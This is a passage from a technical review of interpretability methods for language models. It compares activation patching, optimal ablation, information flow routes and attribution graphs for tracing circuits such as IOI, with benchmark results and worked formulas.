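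Here $\hat h$ is the patched activation, $h_{CL}$ is the average of the natural activations, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate.

On artificial data, training directions using only a version of the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. These directions also worked better on classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance correlated with lower accuracy on these new classes.

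To use the penalty, a researcher must know which values an activation should represent and have natural examples of them. The penalty also helps only when there is a direction to train, so it can't help a researcher who replaces a head's whole output and can adjust only the choice of prompt. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller distances make hidden mechanisms less likely but don't rule them out. They recommend reporting the distance and testing each patch in several contexts.

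### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Ablation raises a similar problem because the replacement value can itself do damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied, from spoofing, the damage done by information that the replacement brings in. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or give later components contradictory information that they never had to handle in training.

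Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

*M*(*x*) is the model's normal output, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output with the component set to *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The constant *a* is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular prompt. Li and Janson optimize *a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output.

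No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can do better. Resample ablation draws its values at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants and can't be lower than the best constant's loss. If three equally likely values give losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, resampling gives 0.5 on average, while always using the first gives 0.2.

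Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task, for every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. The third column of the table shows optimal ablation's loss as a percentage of each method's loss, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from matched counterfactual prompts.

| Replacement | What it can add besides removing information | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched counterfactuals |
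|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A value that the component may never produce | 11% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | A blend of outputs that may match no prompt | 33% | 0.825 |
| Output on a random IOI prompt | The names and word order of another sentence | 18% | 0.828 |
| Output on a matched prompt with new names | The new names | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | Whatever helps the model most on average | 100% | 0.907 |

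Li and Janson argue that spoofing accounts for the whole difference in loss between optimal ablation and other ablation methods. If so, most of the damage from zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling doesn't come from losing the information that the component supplied. Matched counterfactuals give a loss much closer to that of optimal ablation. They preserve the sentence structure, which avoids contradictions but leaves some information about the prompt in place.

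Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to evaluate whole circuits. The 1,000-edge IOI circuits they found had a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They attribute the improvement to less spoofing. But they trained the constants together with the circuit, so some of the improvement may come from constants that help perform the task.

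Comparison with hand-traced circuits gives this explanation some support. With optimal ablation, the best automatically found IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29% lower loss. With the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the manual one had 84–85% lower loss. The manual circuit came from a detailed study of the model, so a test in which it scores close to the best possible is more believable than one in which it scores far worse. This assumes that the manual circuit is roughly right, and its poor completeness scores cast some doubt on that.

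Optimal ablation also localized factual recall more precisely. Li and Janson replaced the subject's encoding with a trained constant, instead of adding random noise to it, and then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. The most important group recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

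The definition doesn't require the optimal constant to be an activation that the model could produce. Gradient descent could in principle find a value that helps the model through a dormant route, much as DAS did in the MLP. The ablation would then make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson show that their constant does the least damage, but it isn't necessarily the most natural value.

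### Does the replacement change the conclusion?

Later researchers have used optimal ablation, but it hasn't become the standard. Mueller and colleagues implemented it as one option for circuit discovery in the MIB benchmark. They train a vector for each component separately, for up to 1,000 steps, then use these vectors in place of counterfactual activations. This takes far more computation than computing an average. Also, the vector that works best when one component is removed may not work best when a circuit test removes hundreds at once.

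*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions optimal ablation as an alternative but uses zero ablation for its main experiments. It repeats those experiments with mean ablation to check that the results don't depend on the choice of ablation method.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows why such checks are useful. With resample ablation, the circuits' slight advantage on words from their own frequency band was statistically significant in all five models. With zero ablation, the advantage vanished, and in two models it reversed. With mean ablation, it wasn't significant in any model. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the inserted activations, not from circuits that specialise in rare or common words.

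The evidence for that conclusion is limited because zero ablation reduced edge-level accuracy to 0.5% or less in the three larger models, so the bands could hardly differ. Mean ablation allows a better comparison because the circuits still had accuracies of 14% to 68%.

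## Do methods without patching avoid these limits?

Researchers can also trace circuits without replacing any activations. In attribution, they run the model once on an ordinary prompt and calculate how much each part contributed to the computation. Ferrando and Voita, who objected to the 01 prompts in Greater-Than, use attribution in their method, information flow routes. They claim that the method needs no hand-made templates, extracts the important subgraph automatically from a single run, and can't trigger self-repair because it makes no intervention.

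### Information flow routes

The method treats every state of the residual stream as a sum. After an MLP layer, for example, the state is the previous state plus the MLP's output. Ferrando and Voita also split each attention head's output into one vector for every token that the head attends to. The search then works backwards:

1. Start with the final state of the residual stream at the last token.
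2. List the vectors that add up to this state, and score each one by its closeness to the sum.
3. Keep the vectors that score above a threshold τ.
4. Move down to the states that those vectors came from, and repeat.

If the state is $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of one vector is its share of the total proximity:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j,y) = \max(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0)$$

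Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the three vectors (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 2), which has a size of 6. They differ from the sum by 1, 4 and 7, so their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, and their importances are 5/7, 2/7 and 0.

The third vector scores zero because it points against the sum, even though removing it would change the sum to (5, 2). A head that mainly suppresses what other heads have written could be left out of the graph for the same reason. The formula also measures closeness to the whole state, most of which may be unrelated to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

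The method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can include an S-inhibition head only for what the head adds to the residual stream at the "to" token. It can't capture the head's effect on where the name movers attend, which is the head's main role in Wang and colleagues' account.

### Do they make templates unnecessary?

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but they also included several other heads that took part in nearly every prediction. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for prompts containing three different names. The Greater-Than routes also included many heads besides the known ones.

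A researcher can therefore run the method without a counterfactual, but needs one to separate the task from everything else the model does. The comparison also shows only whether a head took part, not whether it wrote something different. Previous-token heads took part on both kinds of prompt, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that they aren't specific to IOI. Yet one of them ranked seventh of 144 heads when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from prompts with three names. Both results make sense if the head does a general job and the IOI circuit uses its output.

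The method is more useful for questions that have no obvious counterfactual. Ferrando and Voita ran it on 1,000 sentences of general text in Llama 2-7B and found that almost all previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. The most important heads for addition scored among the lowest on general text. This would have been hard to find by patching, because general text has no single alternative to patch from.

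### Speed, thresholds and a benchmark

The method took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. Its speed advantage over gradient approximations of patching is smaller, since they also need only a few passes.

The method traces the circuit automatically, but a person still has to choose the threshold τ. Ferrando and Voita used 0.04 for an example IOI graph, 0.03 to compare their routes with patching, and 0.01 for graphs of Llama 2. MLP layers generally score higher than attention heads because the method doesn't split MLP layers into smaller parts. Separate thresholds for the two might correct for this, but Ferrando and Voita didn't try that.

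Mueller and colleagues included the method in their MIB benchmark, which replaces all activations outside a circuit with counterfactual ones. The table gives the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Gemma-2 2B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
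| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On IOI in the two largest models, information flow routes did worse than random edges. However, the test favours EAP-IG, which finds its circuits using the same counterfactuals as the test. Information flow routes are meant to capture everything that contributed to the output, so they may include many edges for computation that the model does on both the original and counterfactual prompts.

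Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit. In that model, information flow routes and EAP-IG identified the right edges equally well, each with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, while patching each edge separately scored 0.28. This is one artificial model, but the result suggests that the poor scores in the table are partly due to what the benchmark measures.

### What happens to self-repair?

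Ferrando and Voita are right that their method can't trigger self-repair. It scores the name movers on what they write in the intact model, whether or not other heads could replace them, so one can't predict from the scores that removing all three would lower the logit difference by only 5%. The method will also miss a backup head that writes almost nothing until another head is missing.

Gradient methods also leave the forward pass unchanged, but self-repair can still distort their scores. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found self-repair inside attention heads on every input they examined (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, another version of the GIM paper). It occurred 65 to 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Information flow routes avoid this distortion because they use no gradients.

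### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLP layers often do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore builds graphs from features, which are learned units that tend to respond to something a person can recognise. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Only around a hundred features are active at each token. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

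To explain the model's output on one prompt, they build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's errors in reproducing the MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features, and add the errors back as constants.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

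On this prompt, the result gives exactly the same output as the original. Each active feature's input is now a plain sum, so its sources can be read off without patching. A source feature *s* contributes

$$a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature *t*, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between them, including paths through attention heads. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.4, the source contributes 1.2.

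### Pruning and grouping the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into each node to shares of its total input, ignoring their signs. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*A* is the matrix of shares and *I* is the identity matrix. If a word supplies 0.5 of a feature's input and the feature supplies 0.4 of the logit's input, that path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. For one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes, and raising the threshold to 95% left 236. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chosen by hand. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a limit even earlier by tracing inputs only for the 7,500 most influential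 features.

People then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Labelling was also error-prone. In their study of addition, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

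Later work has reduced some of this labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) clusters the features automatically once someone has built the graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, but human experts still derive the final circuit.

### What the graph leaves out

A researcher can build an attribution graph for any prompt without a counterfactual. But the graph contains only active features, and sometimes what matters is that a feature is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". They expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses, so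 researchers will often still have to design contrasting prompts.

Freezing the attention weights also removes part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows that information came from "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. An attribution graph for IOI would have the same gap, because most of that task is choosing which name to attend to.

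*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) addresses this with a second step that traces an attention score back to pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. The resulting IOI circuits agreed closely with the ones researchers had built from whole heads.

They also argue that a circuit can be evaluated without triggering backup heads. In their graph, the contributions from the starting nodes add up exactly to the activation under study, so a researcher can calculate how much of it a subgraph accounts for. But this calculation uses the attention weights from the intact run, and those weights could change if someone removed the rest of the model.

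### A substitute for the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its conclusions apply to the original model only if the two work in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs can't show that they do, because two different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every test.

Without the error corrections, the outputs often don't match the original model's. The largest transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original in 50% of cases. They tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure.

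The corrections restore the output on a given prompt, but they enter the graph as error nodes with no inputs, so tracing stops there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder by the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. The best reached 0.617, so about 38% of the influence began at error nodes.

One way to avoid substitutes such as transcoders is to trace the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with gradients in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. Their circuits have no transcoder errors, but gradients only estimate what an intervention would do.

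### Why the graphs need interventions

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model and running it. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the size of the sum and its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The tests supported the separation into two paths better than they supported the account of the exact arithmetic.

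A broader test on 20 prompts in the 18-layer model compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72. When matching changes were made to the original and the replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

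These tests leave out some of the second-order effects that make patching hard to interpret. The researchers hold attention weights fixed. They also calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, which prevents the features in that range from responding to the change. A direct edge between two features is therefore almost certain to pass, and only the effects further along are a real test. The tests in the case studies are even more lenient, because the researchers usually picked the range of layers with the largest effect.

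A failed test is also ambiguous. Ameisen and colleagues note that inactive components might respond to an ablation and dampen its effect, so a small change could mean either that the graph is wrong or that those components compensated for the ablation.

### Proposing with attribution, testing with patching

Attribution and patching measure different things, and a component can score high on one and low on the other without either being mistaken.

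| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Which vectors made up the states behind a prediction | Whether the output would change without them |
| Attribution graphs | How the features' inputs add up in a substitute that matches the model on one prompt | Why heads attended where they did, and whether the original works the same way |
| Gradient approximations | Roughly how the output would respond to patching each part | The true effect where the response is curved or parts interact |
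| Patching | How the output changes when a part takes a different value | How much of the change comes from other parts responding |

To save compute, many researchers use attribution methods to pick candidate components, then patch only those. Information flow routes and gradient approximations can score every edge in a few passes. An attribution graph takes longer, because the computation grows with the number of active features, but exact patching needs a separate run for every edge. Patching a short list of candidates is practical, and it provides the direct evidence of dependence that attribution lacks. The researcher still has to choose a replacement value and a metric, but for far fewer components.

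If researchers patch only the components that attribution proposes, they don't test the ones it missed. Kramár and colleagues' method also patches random groups of low-scoring components, so it can catch some of these omissions. It would still tend to miss a dormant backup, because the high-scoring heads that the backup could replace stay intact during this patching.
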